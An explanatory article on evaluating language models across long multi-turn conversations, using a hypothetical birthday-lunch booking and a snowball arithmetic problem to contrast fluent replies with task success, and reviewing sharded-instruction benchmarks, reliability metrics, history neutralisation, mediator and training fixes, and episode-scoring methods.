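# Measuring how language models behave over long interactions, separately from how fluently they write

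## What is measured, and why fluent text does not show it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one as a chatbot or assistant, over many messages. They ask for something, read the answer, add a detail they had left out, change their minds, and perhaps come back the next day. Tests of these models were originally built around a single question with a single answer. Evaluating long interactions means finding out whether a model keeps track of a task throughout a conversation, takes in what the person tells it, and could do the same again.

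A model can write well and still behave badly over a long interaction. Current models almost always produce grammatical, agreeable sentences, so an evaluator who judges a transcript by how it sounds can easily give high marks to a conversation that failed. Tests need to be designed so that good prose alone is not enough for a high score.

### A conversation that reads well and fails

Suppose Nadia is organising a lunch for her father's seventieth birthday, using an assistant that can search restaurant listings and make bookings. She asks for a restaurant that can seat eight on Saturday and mentions that her father uses a wheelchair. The assistant congratulates the family and suggests three restaurants, all step-free.

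In the second exchange she adds that he hates a fuss. The assistant takes this to mean he wants somewhere quiet, and drops the liveliest of the three with a graceful sentence about intimate settings. In the third, Nadia explains that he loves a noisy room but doesn't want speeches or a cake with candles. The assistant thanks her for clarifying, then recommends a peaceful bistro with a private room. According to the listing, that room is up a flight of stairs, but the assistant doesn't mention them.

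In the fourth exchange, Nadia says a cousin is coming too, which makes nine, and asks whether the bistro does a good fish dish. The assistant says it does and describes the dish well. In the fifth, Nadia tells the assistant to go ahead, and it books the upstairs room for eight. In the sixth, she asks for a short invitation, and the assistant writes a warm, polished paragraph promising a toast and a birthday cake.

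There is little to object to in any one of the six replies when it is read alone. But the table booked for Saturday is for eight people and is at the top of a staircase, while the party has nine people, one of them in a wheelchair.

This conversation does well on *fluency*, which is how grammatical, natural and locally coherent a piece of text is when read on its own. A *turn* is one message from either side, so the conversation has twelve turns, or six *exchanges* of one user message and one reply. Some researchers call the pair a turn, so an "eight-turn" conversation may contain eight messages or sixteen. An *episode* is the complete interaction, here from the first message to the invitation.

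The *interaction horizon* is how many turns, sessions or days of earlier interaction the model must take into account. To make the booking properly in the fifth exchange, the assistant must account for the wheelchair mentioned in the first and the cousin mentioned in the fourth. If Nadia had mentioned the wheelchair in a different chat last month, the horizon would span both sessions, even though the conversation would be shorter. Horizon therefore differs from length. A quiz of a hundred unrelated questions, for example, is long but has almost no horizon.

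*Robustness* is how little performance falls when the user, the wording, the order of information or the length of the conversation changes. If the assistant books correctly when Nadia puts everything in her opening message, but fails when she supplies the same facts one at a time, it is not robust. *Reliability* is how consistently it succeeds when the same task is repeated. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so ten runs of Nadia's conversation might end in six good bookings and four bad ones, and no single transcript would reveal this. *Personalisation* means fitting a response to what the model knows or can infer about a user. When Nadia says "he hates a fuss", she means no speeches, but another user might well use the same words to ask for a quiet table.

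### Why good replies do not add up to a good episode

Part of the explanation lies in how developers train these models. At each position in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a text of N tokens, training minimises the average surprise:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | everything before it)

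*Perplexity* is the exponential of this average, e^L, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Perplexity averages over every token, so one serious error can have little effect on it. Suppose the correct confirmation for Nadia is 200 tokens long. The model gives 199 of them a probability of 0.9, but gives "nine" only 0.01 because it still puts most of the probability on "eight". Its perplexity on that text is about 1.14, compared with 1.11 if it had given "nine" a probability of 0.9 as well. If the text were ten times as long, with the same single error, the figures would be 1.114 and 1.111, although the booking would be just as wrong.

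Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, for a wide class of Transformers, the design behind most language models. The task was to read a string of zeros and ones and copy it. If a model copies some endless pattern with complete certainty at every length, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and its average log-perplexity on those strings approaches zero as they grow. For example, a long row of zeros and the same row ending in a one produce almost the same predictions, so the model writes a zero in place of the final one. The penalty for that error is capped, so its effect on the average shrinks as the string gets longer. They also saw the pattern in a small Transformer that they trained for the purpose and, more noisily, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Copying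 bits is very different from conversation, but a guest count is a similar target because it is a short item that determines whether the output is correct, surrounded by text that is easy to predict.

Next-token training is usually followed by training on human judgments, in which people rate or compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind that score well. To see what such ratings reward, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first said what mattered to them in an AI response and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Participants put helpfulness and factuality at the top, at nearly 90 out of 100. Yet among replies to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the text measures the researchers had designed to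 match those priorities. These are associations, and text measures of factuality are rough, so the result doesn't show that people don't care about facts. But people may judge facts partly by tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) showed experimentally that an assertive tone, like that of Nadia's assistant, which never sounded unsure, led raters to judge replies as more factual than they were.

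Chen and colleagues also analysed only first replies, so they could not measure whether a model forgets what was said earlier in a conversation.

Open recipes for training chat models also consist mostly of single-turn data, as Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) note in *TurnWise*. They added 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to one stage of training for Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) then compared Olmo's replies at the end of a conversation with its replies to the same requests without the earlier turns. The replies given in conversation won 35.0% of the time without the extra data and 41.2% with it, where 50% would mean no loss from the conversation. So some of the weakness probably comes from too little multi-turn training. However, the judge was still comparing texts, and the requests were self-contained, so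 this is a fairly easy test of whether a model can keep track of a task.

The user's needs are partly hidden even from a model with plenty of practice. The assistant had only one short hint of what Nadia meant by a fuss, though it could have asked her. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models often fill in the missing details themselves, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. Rewards for single replies encourage this, because a question looks less helpful than an answer to anyone who reads only that reply.

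*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this point. Let g be the user's goal, which the model cannot see directly. The reward that matters, R*, is for the whole conversation given g. Conventional training rewards each reply separately, with R(m₁), R(m₂) and so on, and a higher sum of these rewards does not necessarily mean a higher R*. In the paper's example, a model drafts a good introduction to an article and then a good conclusion, but the two don't belong together.

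They instead scored each candidate reply by simulating the next few exchanges and judging how well the whole conversation had gone. With this change, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) went from 11.0% to 16.5% on difficult mathematics problems that it worked through with another language model playing the user. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised its score only to 12.5%. In a separate trial, 201 people wrote documents with one of several assistants, and those with the retrained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time. The mathematics scores are still low, and higher satisfaction does not necessarily mean better documents. But the comparison suggests that the passive habit comes partly from what training rewards.

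Before each reply, a chat model normally reads the whole conversation so far, including its own messages, so a mistake in the second exchange is part of the input to the third. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using a data-analysis method called UMAP and three exchanges later wanted a different method, t-SNE. The model carried a UMAP setting over into the new code, which broke it. When its previous reply was removed from the input, the model wrote the code correctly.

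Across 150 real conversations, a judge model flagged this kind of contamination in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or about 14%. The most common form was the one Nadia met, where the user corrects the model or gives a new instruction but the model still follows its earlier reply. Huang and colleagues then swapped the earlier replies for unrelated filler of the same length, and the contamination disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. That result was partly guaranteed, since a model cannot carry over code that is no longer there. Their arithmetic problems, in which the user gives the details piece by piece, provide better evidence, because accuracy partly recovered once the model no longer saw its own earlier attempts.

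*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) directly edited models' chat histories to contain more or fewer past errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made afterward, and larger models were no less affected.

Deleting the model's side of the conversation sometimes works. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which a second model rebuilds the request from the user's messages alone and discards the old replies when it finds a problem. On programming tasks chosen for their difficulty, this raised success from 15.8% to 64.4%, though the researchers regenerated only the last reply of each conversation. But when they removed all the model's messages in a customer-service test that required software tools, success fell to 0% for every model, because the results of earlier tool calls existed nowhere else. Nadia's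 assistant likewise needs its earlier turns to know which restaurants it has already looked up.

In that work, when the second model could read the first one's reasoning while extracting the user's requirements, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. Telling the second model to ignore the reasoning did not close the gap. A judge model that reads a transcript to decide what the user wanted may well pick up the first model's misreading in the same way.

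Success is judged over the whole episode, so one wrong value in a tool call can undo eleven good turns. Small chances of error also accumulate as a conversation grows. A failure can even be spread across many turns without appearing in any single one. *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a common failure among models running interactive stories, in which each instalment sounds good but the plot never moves. A reader grading instalments one at a time would have trouble saying which of them was at fault.

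### Perplexity, Meena and the case for fluency

There is a reasonable case for judging replies one at a time, and it looked even stronger some years ago. Huang, Choshen and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn conversations can be answered from the current message alone. For those turns, the quality of the single reply is most of what there is to measure.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (January 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google researchers trained it to minimise perplexity on social media conversations. To test whether this made it a better conversation partner, they had people judge whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. "I don't know" often makes sense but is rarely specific. The chatbot's score was the average of the percentage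 of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Across versions of Meena in live chats, perplexity correlated strongly with this score, accounting for 93% of its variation (R² = 0.93).

This was reasonable evidence for short, open-ended chat. Judging whether a reply makes sense after a couple of messages is close to judging whether it is a plausible continuation, and next-token prediction trains models to produce plausible continuations. Chatbots of the time also still produced a lot of nonsense, so there were many visible faults that better prediction could remove.

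The evaluation reveals much less about long interactions. The fixed test contexts were one to three turns long and the live chats ran from 14 to 28 turns, which the researchers thought might be too short to test longer-term memory. Raters labelled replies one by one, but about a third of the base model's live chats contained repetition across turns, which is a fault of the conversation more than of any single reply. The people in those chats also had no task to complete, such as making a booking, so the chats did not test whether the model could complete one correctly.

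The Meena comparison was also among versions of one system. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on short texts consistently predicts how well models do on short tasks, but on long texts several groups found that the perplexity scores of different models did not track their comprehension. The link reappeared when researchers used various methods to extend the context length of a single base model, a comparison similar to the one among versions of Meena.

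*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that LLaMA2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, achieved perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. This is probably because most tokens are predictable from the few sentences before them, so a model can score well without using anything further back. The survey also reports that computing perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant context restores much of the correlation. This helps when measuring how well a model predicts an existing long text. In a conversation, however, the later text depends on what the model does. Nadia's third message would have been different if the second reply had been a question.

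Tests with several turns became common after ChatGPT made chat the usual way to use a language model. According to Laban and Hayashi, most of them still break the conversation into subtasks that a judge can score separately, so they don't test whether the model can combine what the user said at different times. To measure the properties in Nadia's conversation, an evaluator has to change something on purpose and then score something other than the prose.

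| Property | What the evaluator must vary | What must be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The prompt | Grammar, naturalness and local coherence of each reply, read alone |
| Performance over an interaction horizon | The number of turns, sessions or days between a fact and the moment it matters | Whether the later action respects the fact (a step-free table for nine) |
| Robustness | The user, wording, order of information or length, with the task held fixed | How far success falls from the unchanged version |
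| Reliability | Nothing: run the same task again | How often the model succeeds across runs |
| Personalisation | The user behind the same request | Whether the response fits this user's needs better than a response meant for someone else |

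## Comparing one message with many turns on the same task

A model that fails in a long conversation may have found the task too hard anyway. Nadia's upstairs table is evidence of a problem with conversation only if the same assistant would have booked correctly had she put everything in one message. To measure the effect of the conversation, an evaluator has to keep the task fixed and change only whether the user gives it in one message or over many turns. Laban and Hayashi built their 2025 experiment around this comparison, and much of the later work uses their method or tasks.

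### One problem, delivered three ways

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem about a boy, Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will take to have 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

In the *FULL* condition, the model gets this problem in its original wording, in a single message.

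In the *SHARDED* condition, the model gets the problem in pieces. Laban and Hayashi split each task into a *sharded instruction*, a set of short statements, or shards, that together contain everything in the original. A language model proposed the shards, and the researchers checked and edited them. Jay's problem has five. The first is the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the fight, and the others cover the sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It opens with the first shard, then reveals at most one more in each message, picking whichever fits the conversation and rewording it to sound natural.

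A model given the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60, but not yet told about the melting, can validly calculate an answer of three hours. When a later message mentions the melting, the model has to discard that answer and work the problem out again from the facts.

The *CONCAT* condition puts all the shards into one message as a bulleted list. It is needed because splitting a problem changes the wording and might drop information. If the shards had left out the melting, every model would fail in the SHARDED condition, and the conversation would seem to be the cause. But if a model solves the CONCAT version, the shards contain everything it needs, so missing information can't explain a failure in the SHARDED condition.

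On average, models scored about 95% as well with CONCAT as with FULL. This figure is partly a result of selection, since Laban and Hayashi kept only instructions on which CONCAT reached at least 80% of the FULL score in trial runs. That is a sensible way to ensure that the shards are complete, but it means the 95% is weak evidence of how well models cope with rewording in general. The simulated user also rewords each shard a second time, which CONCAT doesn't test. To check this step, the researchers read 200 conversations and judged about 98% valid.

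After each reply, a classifier checks whether the model has given a complete answer. If it has, the program grades the answer with the original benchmark's test, and a correct answer ends the conversation. A model in the SHARDED condition can therefore make several attempts, while a model in the FULL condition gets one. The extra attempts favour the SHARDED condition, so they should make the measured drop smaller.

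### What the 2025 experiment found

Laban and Hayashi found that all 15 models they tested did worse on all six tasks when the instruction arrived in pieces. The tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. They used 600 instructions and ran each one ten times per model and condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the scores show how models performed in spring 2025.

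The paper gives the size of the drop as 39%, 35% and 25 points in different places. Its table of results supports the 39%. Dividing the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each model and task gives 61% on average, so the models lost 39% of what they had scored with one message. The 25 points are a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of 28%, and the table doesn't reproduce those two averages. The 35% appears in the caption of an opening figure without a calculation. It may be a difference in points, because the table's averages on the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring fall from about 84 to 49.

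Laban and Hayashi published the latest version of the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, where it won a best paper award, according to *Lost in Conversation*, Microsoft's code page for the experiment. Later papers that cite this version give the drop as 39%, which is the figure to use and is a relative loss.

Two smaller experiments help show what causes the drop. In one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence documents from German, receiving two new sentences with each message. They scored about as well as when they saw the whole document at once. A model can translate each pair of sentences without changing its earlier work, so splitting the task across messages doesn't lower scores by itself. Scores drop when a new message changes the whole answer, as the detail about melting does.

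The researchers also split the same 31 instructions into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. Both models became much less consistent with just two pieces, and splitting the instructions more finely made little further difference.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of each instruction make it possible to ask whether a model has become worse at a task or only less consistent. Laban and Hayashi give every run a score from 0 to 100 and calculate three numbers for each instruction:

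- average performance, the mean of the ten scores
- *aptitude*, the 90th percentile of the scores, which stands for a good run
- *unreliability*, the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which stands for the distance between a good run and a bad one

They then averaged each number over all instructions. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a given instruction, good and bad runs of the conversation scored about 50 points apart. They concluded that models in conversation lose much more reliability than ability.

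On four of the six tasks, however, a run is simply right (100) or wrong (0), and percentiles of ten such scores behave strangely. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest. With linear interpolation, the usual method, the 90th percentile lies a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the first score to the second. This leaves very few possible results:

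| Correct runs out of ten | Average performance | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem in two of ten attempts gets the same aptitude score as one that solves it every time. Any number of successes from two to eight gives the maximum unreliability score.

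Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each instruction given in one message and a 65% chance when the instruction is split across several, independently on every run. Its expected aptitude would be almost exactly 100 in both conditions, while its expected unreliability would rise from about 30 to about 92. Only the chance of success has changed, but the change appears almost entirely as a loss of reliability. For tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, part of the finding that reliability falls more than aptitude therefore comes from how the metrics are defined.

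The split between aptitude and unreliability is still partly informative. In an example from the paper, a model averages 60% by always solving six instructions out of ten and never solving the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is zero. The real models were less consistent. In conversation, they solved most of the tasks they could do in one message on some runs and failed them on others. But to find out how often a model can repeat a success, it is better to count successes directly, as pass^k does by measuring the probability that a model succeeds in all of k independent runs.

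Reducing the randomness in the model's output didn't make it reliable over many turns either. Setting the randomness to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability in the FULL condition from 17.8 to 2.8, but in the SHARDED condition it stayed around 30, even when the simulated user's randomness was also zero. In practice, models still vary a little at this setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

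### Newer models

In 2026 several groups repeated the comparison with newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran five models on the original six tasks. All five still scored lower when they received a task in pieces (SHARDED) than when they received it in one message (FULL). On a 0 to 100 scale, the average gap across the tasks was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest FULL score but not the smallest gap.

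However, they limited every reply to 1,000 tokens. Laban and Hayashi had set the same limit for ordinary models but allowed 10,000 tokens for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If the limit cut off replies from some of the newer models, it could have lowered their scores in both conditions, possibly by different amounts, so the gaps for Luna and Grok are rough estimates.

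It's also risky to compare gaps across papers. GPT-4o lost about 28 points over the six tasks in the 2025 experiment and 19 in this one, where Li and colleagues set the randomness to zero and graded only the last reply. Within their results, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost about six points less than GPT-4o, so there seems to be some progress, but not much.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured much larger drops. They used only the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring and put the shards in a more logical order. GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. GPT-5.2 scored below the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, which got 53.6% when given the task in pieces. So a model's general ability does not reliably predict its score in this test.

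### When the model has to look things up

The CONCAT condition matters more when a model has to search for its answer, because wording affects what the search finds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split up 750 questions that each require facts from different documents. They tested ten models with seven search methods, and with no search, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with the reference answer. When the search used everything the user had said so far, scores fell by 5.1 points (11.7%) from FULL to SHARDED. When it used only the latest message, they fell by 7.1 points.

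The difference between FULL and CONCAT measures the effect of rewording, and the difference between CONCAT and SHARDED measures the effect of spreading the pieces over a conversation. With BM25, a classic keyword search, rewording lowered the score by 11.7 points, but the conversation raised it by 5.2 because every new message triggered another search. With HippoRAG, a search method that first has a language model pick out the names in a query, rewording lowered the score by only 1.4 points and the conversation lowered it by another 3.4. An evaluator who compared only FULL with SHARDED would have seen losses of 6.5 and 4.8 points and could easily have assumed that they had the same cause.

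Even when the search had turned up every necessary passage in both conditions, answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower. The drop also varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7.

Handa and Azad also calculated aptitude and unreliability, using five runs per question. Aptitude fell by 1.9 points and unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7. Their scoring allows partial credit, so the ceiling described above probably matters less here, though short answers are often entirely right or entirely wrong.

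### When the user changes the request

Jay's problem stays the same throughout, and the model only learns more about it. Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) simulated users who, in each new message, either reveal a detail, revise an earlier one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking the restaurant they have just found).

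To grade such conversations automatically, the researchers built them backwards. They took a problem with a known answer, made it the user's final request, and invented earlier requests that could have led up to it. The original test could then grade the last answer. These are the results for GPT-5.5, in percent correct:

| Task | One message | Two reveals | Two revisions | Two switches | All six changes |
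|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Searching for hard-to-find facts | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Fixing software | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

When Tack and colleagues gave the details of arithmetic problems late but changed nothing else, GPT-5.5 lost only three points and GPT-5.1 only one. Liu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5.2 dropped from 94.5% to 69.6% on arithmetic problems from the same collection. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear, because the two tests used different simulated users and different selections of problems. Grading doesn't explain it, since Tack and colleagues counted only the final answer, which should make their test harder.

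Switching tasks was harder for the models, at least on arithmetic and database queries. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 after each exchange what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two reveals but only 82% after two switches. Knowing the current request didn't fully solve the problem. When each message restated it in full, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of 80%.

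Some of the other scores should be read with more caution. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on fixing software once requests changed. Several models, including GPT-5.1, reached the limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly by looking through files, so the zeros partly reflect that limit. The samples are also small, with only 50 software problems, which may be why GPT-5.5 seems to improve with revisions.

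There is no equivalent of CONCAT here. The one-message version contains only the final problem, while the conversation also contains abandoned requests and outdated details. The drop therefore combines the effects of changing requests and additional irrelevant text.

### Code that stops working

When a model writes code over many turns, it can satisfy each new request and still break something that worked before, which programmers call a regression. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured how regressions build up over eight requests. The first request is for a short Python function. Later ones add requirements, such as rejecting invalid input, accepting numbers written as text, and adding a cache, and the code must keep doing everything it could already do. After every reply, the researchers reran the tests for the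 original function.

Six models worked through this sequence on 542 tasks. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the tasks ended with less working behaviour than they started with. GPT-4o passed 90.2% of the original tests after the first request and 72.4% after the last. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 87.6% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 76.1% to 31.6%. For most models, the biggest drop came at the second or third request. The new checks on input often rejected values that the function was supposed to accept.

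Four of the researchers classified 384 of the failures. In 55.7% of them, new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, while in only 21.1% the model seemed to have lost track of a requirement. So a test of whether the model remembers earlier requests would miss most of these failures.

Ma and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard. A program reran the tests after each reply, and if the code had become worse, the model got one more try starting from the last working version. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%. But the safeguard used the same tests that produced the score, so developers whose tests cover less should expect a smaller gain.

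The study doesn't show how much of the decline comes from spreading the requirements over several turns, because it didn't test the models with all eight in one message. A function with caching, input checks and conversion is harder to write correctly than a simpler one, however the requirements are given.

### Do the model's own replies cause the drop?

The CONCAT condition shows that missing information isn't the cause. But in a SHARDED conversation, unlike in a single message, the facts arrive at different times and the model's own replies come between them.

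Laban and Hayashi added a final message to the SHARDED conversations that repeated all the shards. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with CONCAT, 59.1% with SHARDED, and 76.6% with SHARDED plus the extra message. That message contained everything in CONCAT, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the model's score.

Premature answers are a likely cause of the drop in performance. On the arithmetic and Python tasks, conversations in which the model first gave a complete answer in the first fifth averaged 30.9%, compared with 64.4% when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since whatever makes a model answer early might also make it fail.

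Li and colleagues directly tested the effect of the model's earlier replies. They took finished SHARDED conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. This *history neutralisation* raised the average score only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7, but there were large changes in both directions. On the tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) now succeeded, while 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) now failed. Overall success on these tasks rose from 69% to 75%.

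The effect also depended on the task. Neutralisation raised scores on tool calls by 22.3 points and lowered them on Python functions by 13.3. A model building a program over several messages probably needs to see what it has written. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points overall, while the other four models gained.

Shorter conversations might be easier regardless of their content, so the researchers also tried filler as long as the original replies. In a set of 264 conversations, short and long filler produced nearly the same gain, 6.9 and 6.8 points. Some failures would also have become successes if the model had tried again. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, neutralisation beat a plain second attempt by a wide margin, but the researchers didn't run this check on the other models.

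They then looked for the replies that made the results worse, using a method they call *Turn Surgery*. They replace one reply with "Acknowledged", keep everything before it and all the user's messages the same, and have the model regenerate its later replies. They tried this on each earlier reply in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with one message. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the score. Of the conversations scored as right or wrong, 48.4% had at least one replacement that turned the failure into a success.

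These percentages overstate the effect, because each conversation had about six replies to try and one improvement was enough. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. The last figure understates the harm, because the selected conversations on right-or-wrong tasks had all failed already and replacing a reply could not make them worse. In the check with Qwen3-14B, the researchers compared 219 replacements with reruns that left the reply in place. Of these replacements, 57 did better, 127 did the same and 35 did worse, with an average gain of 8.5 points over the rerun.

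Harmful replies could come early or late in a conversation, so a rule such as "forget everything but the last exchange" wouldn't reliably remove them. The results suggest that a model's own replies cause some of its failures but also contribute to some of its successes, and nobody can yet tell in advance which replies to remove.

### Or does the model misread the user?

Liu and colleagues think the fault lies in how the model understands the user. Their argument starts from a formula:

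P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is how well the model carries out a known request, and the second is how well it works out the request from the conversation. FULL scores show that models are good at carrying out requests, so the researchers argue that the drop must come from working them out. People leave things unsaid, and the same few words can mean different things from different people. A model trained on data from many people falls back on what an average user would mean. Guessing early is reasonable, given what training rewards. On this view, a bigger or better-trained model can't eliminate the drop, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

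The researchers tested the idea by putting a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows a short list of rules, which another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 60.8% to 81.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also tried summarising the conversation and storing its facts in a memory system. That model scored 73.9% with the mediator, 54.7% with the summary and 56.5% with the memory system.

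The mediator clearly works, but perhaps not because it understands the user better.

The rewritten request also leaves out the assistant's earlier replies, because one of the mediator's rules is to collect details "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the AI's responses. This rule doesn't depend on how a particular person talks, and it would help just as much if the earlier replies were the whole problem.

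The formula has a similar weakness because it assumes that once the model knows what the user wants, the rest of the conversation no longer affects the answer. But in the earlier t-SNE example, a setting left over from the previous reply broke the program even though it was clear what the user wanted.

The claim about missing information doesn't fit this benchmark either. By the last message of a SHARDED conversation, the user has revealed every shard, and the CONCAT scores show that the shards are enough to solve the task. The claim is more convincing for someone like Nadia, who didn't explain what she meant by "a fuss" until the assistant got it wrong. The benchmark can't test that case well, because its simulated users all talk much the same way and always supply the whole problem eventually.

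### Training models to wait

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, found that training on these conversations helps a great deal, which suggests that better training could close the gap. They trained five small open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each in two stages.

In the first stage, the model trains on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until it has the whole problem. In the second, the model learns from a copy of itself rather than from a stronger model. One copy goes through the SHARDED conversation, writing its own replies. The original copy sees the same problem as a CONCAT message and writes an answer. Training then compares the probabilities the two copies give to each token of that answer, and adjusts the copy in the conversation to match the original.

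Chen and colleagues found that on arithmetic problems, the training closed between 75% and 100% of the original gap between CONCAT and SHARDED. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% in SHARDED conversations, level with the 71.5% it had scored with CONCAT. Phi-4, the largest model, rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, against 89.4% with CONCAT. Learning to wait accounted for only part of the improvement, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6% after the first stage alone.

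Most of the improvement carried over to database queries and tool calls after a small amount of extra training on those tasks. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, also made gains, but its CONCAT score on arithmetic fell from 60.2% to 52.6%.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, 2026) reports a smaller improvement from a different method, which rewards a model for correct answers and for not answering too soon. Scores on the benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

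These results suggest that much of the drop comes from a habit that developers can train away, at least in small models. But both methods teach models to hold back from answering, and the test makes this unusually safe because the simulated user never gets impatient and supplies the next piece however many times the model puts off answering. Chen and colleagues also tested a user who states false values and later corrects them, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B stayed about as accurate. They didn't test a user who wants a rough answer straight away.

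## Scoring what happened instead of how it reads

Comparing one message with many turns works only if the evaluator can tell whether a run succeeded. With Jay's snowballs, a program can check that the answer is five hours. Nadia's lunch has no single right answer, so the evaluator has to choose how to score it. A program could look in the restaurant's database afterwards and find a table for eight. It could also go through a checklist of what Nadia asked for, such as nine seats, a step-free table and an invitation that doesn't promise a cake. A judge model could read the transcript and mark it against a rubric, a written set of criteria. The evaluator could also give the judge facts that the messages leave out, such as the line about the stairs in the restaurant's listing. The assistant never mentioned the stairs, so a judge with only the messages couldn't know about them.

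| Method | Evidence | What it misses | How far good prose can raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The database after the episode | Anything said but not recorded, such as a false promise | Not at all |
| Checklist | Particular facts in the database or the text | Requirements that nobody listed | Hardly, if a program does the checking, and more if a judge model does |
| Judge model with a rubric | The transcript | Facts that the transcript leaves out or gets wrong | Potentially a lot |
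| Judge model with hidden facts | The transcript plus the user's goal, the tool results or the right answer | Anything outside the facts supplied | Less, though the judge still reads the prose |

### A flight change, from request to score

The best-known test of final states is τ-bench, released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Each task has a simulated customer, a company policy, a set of software tools and a small database.

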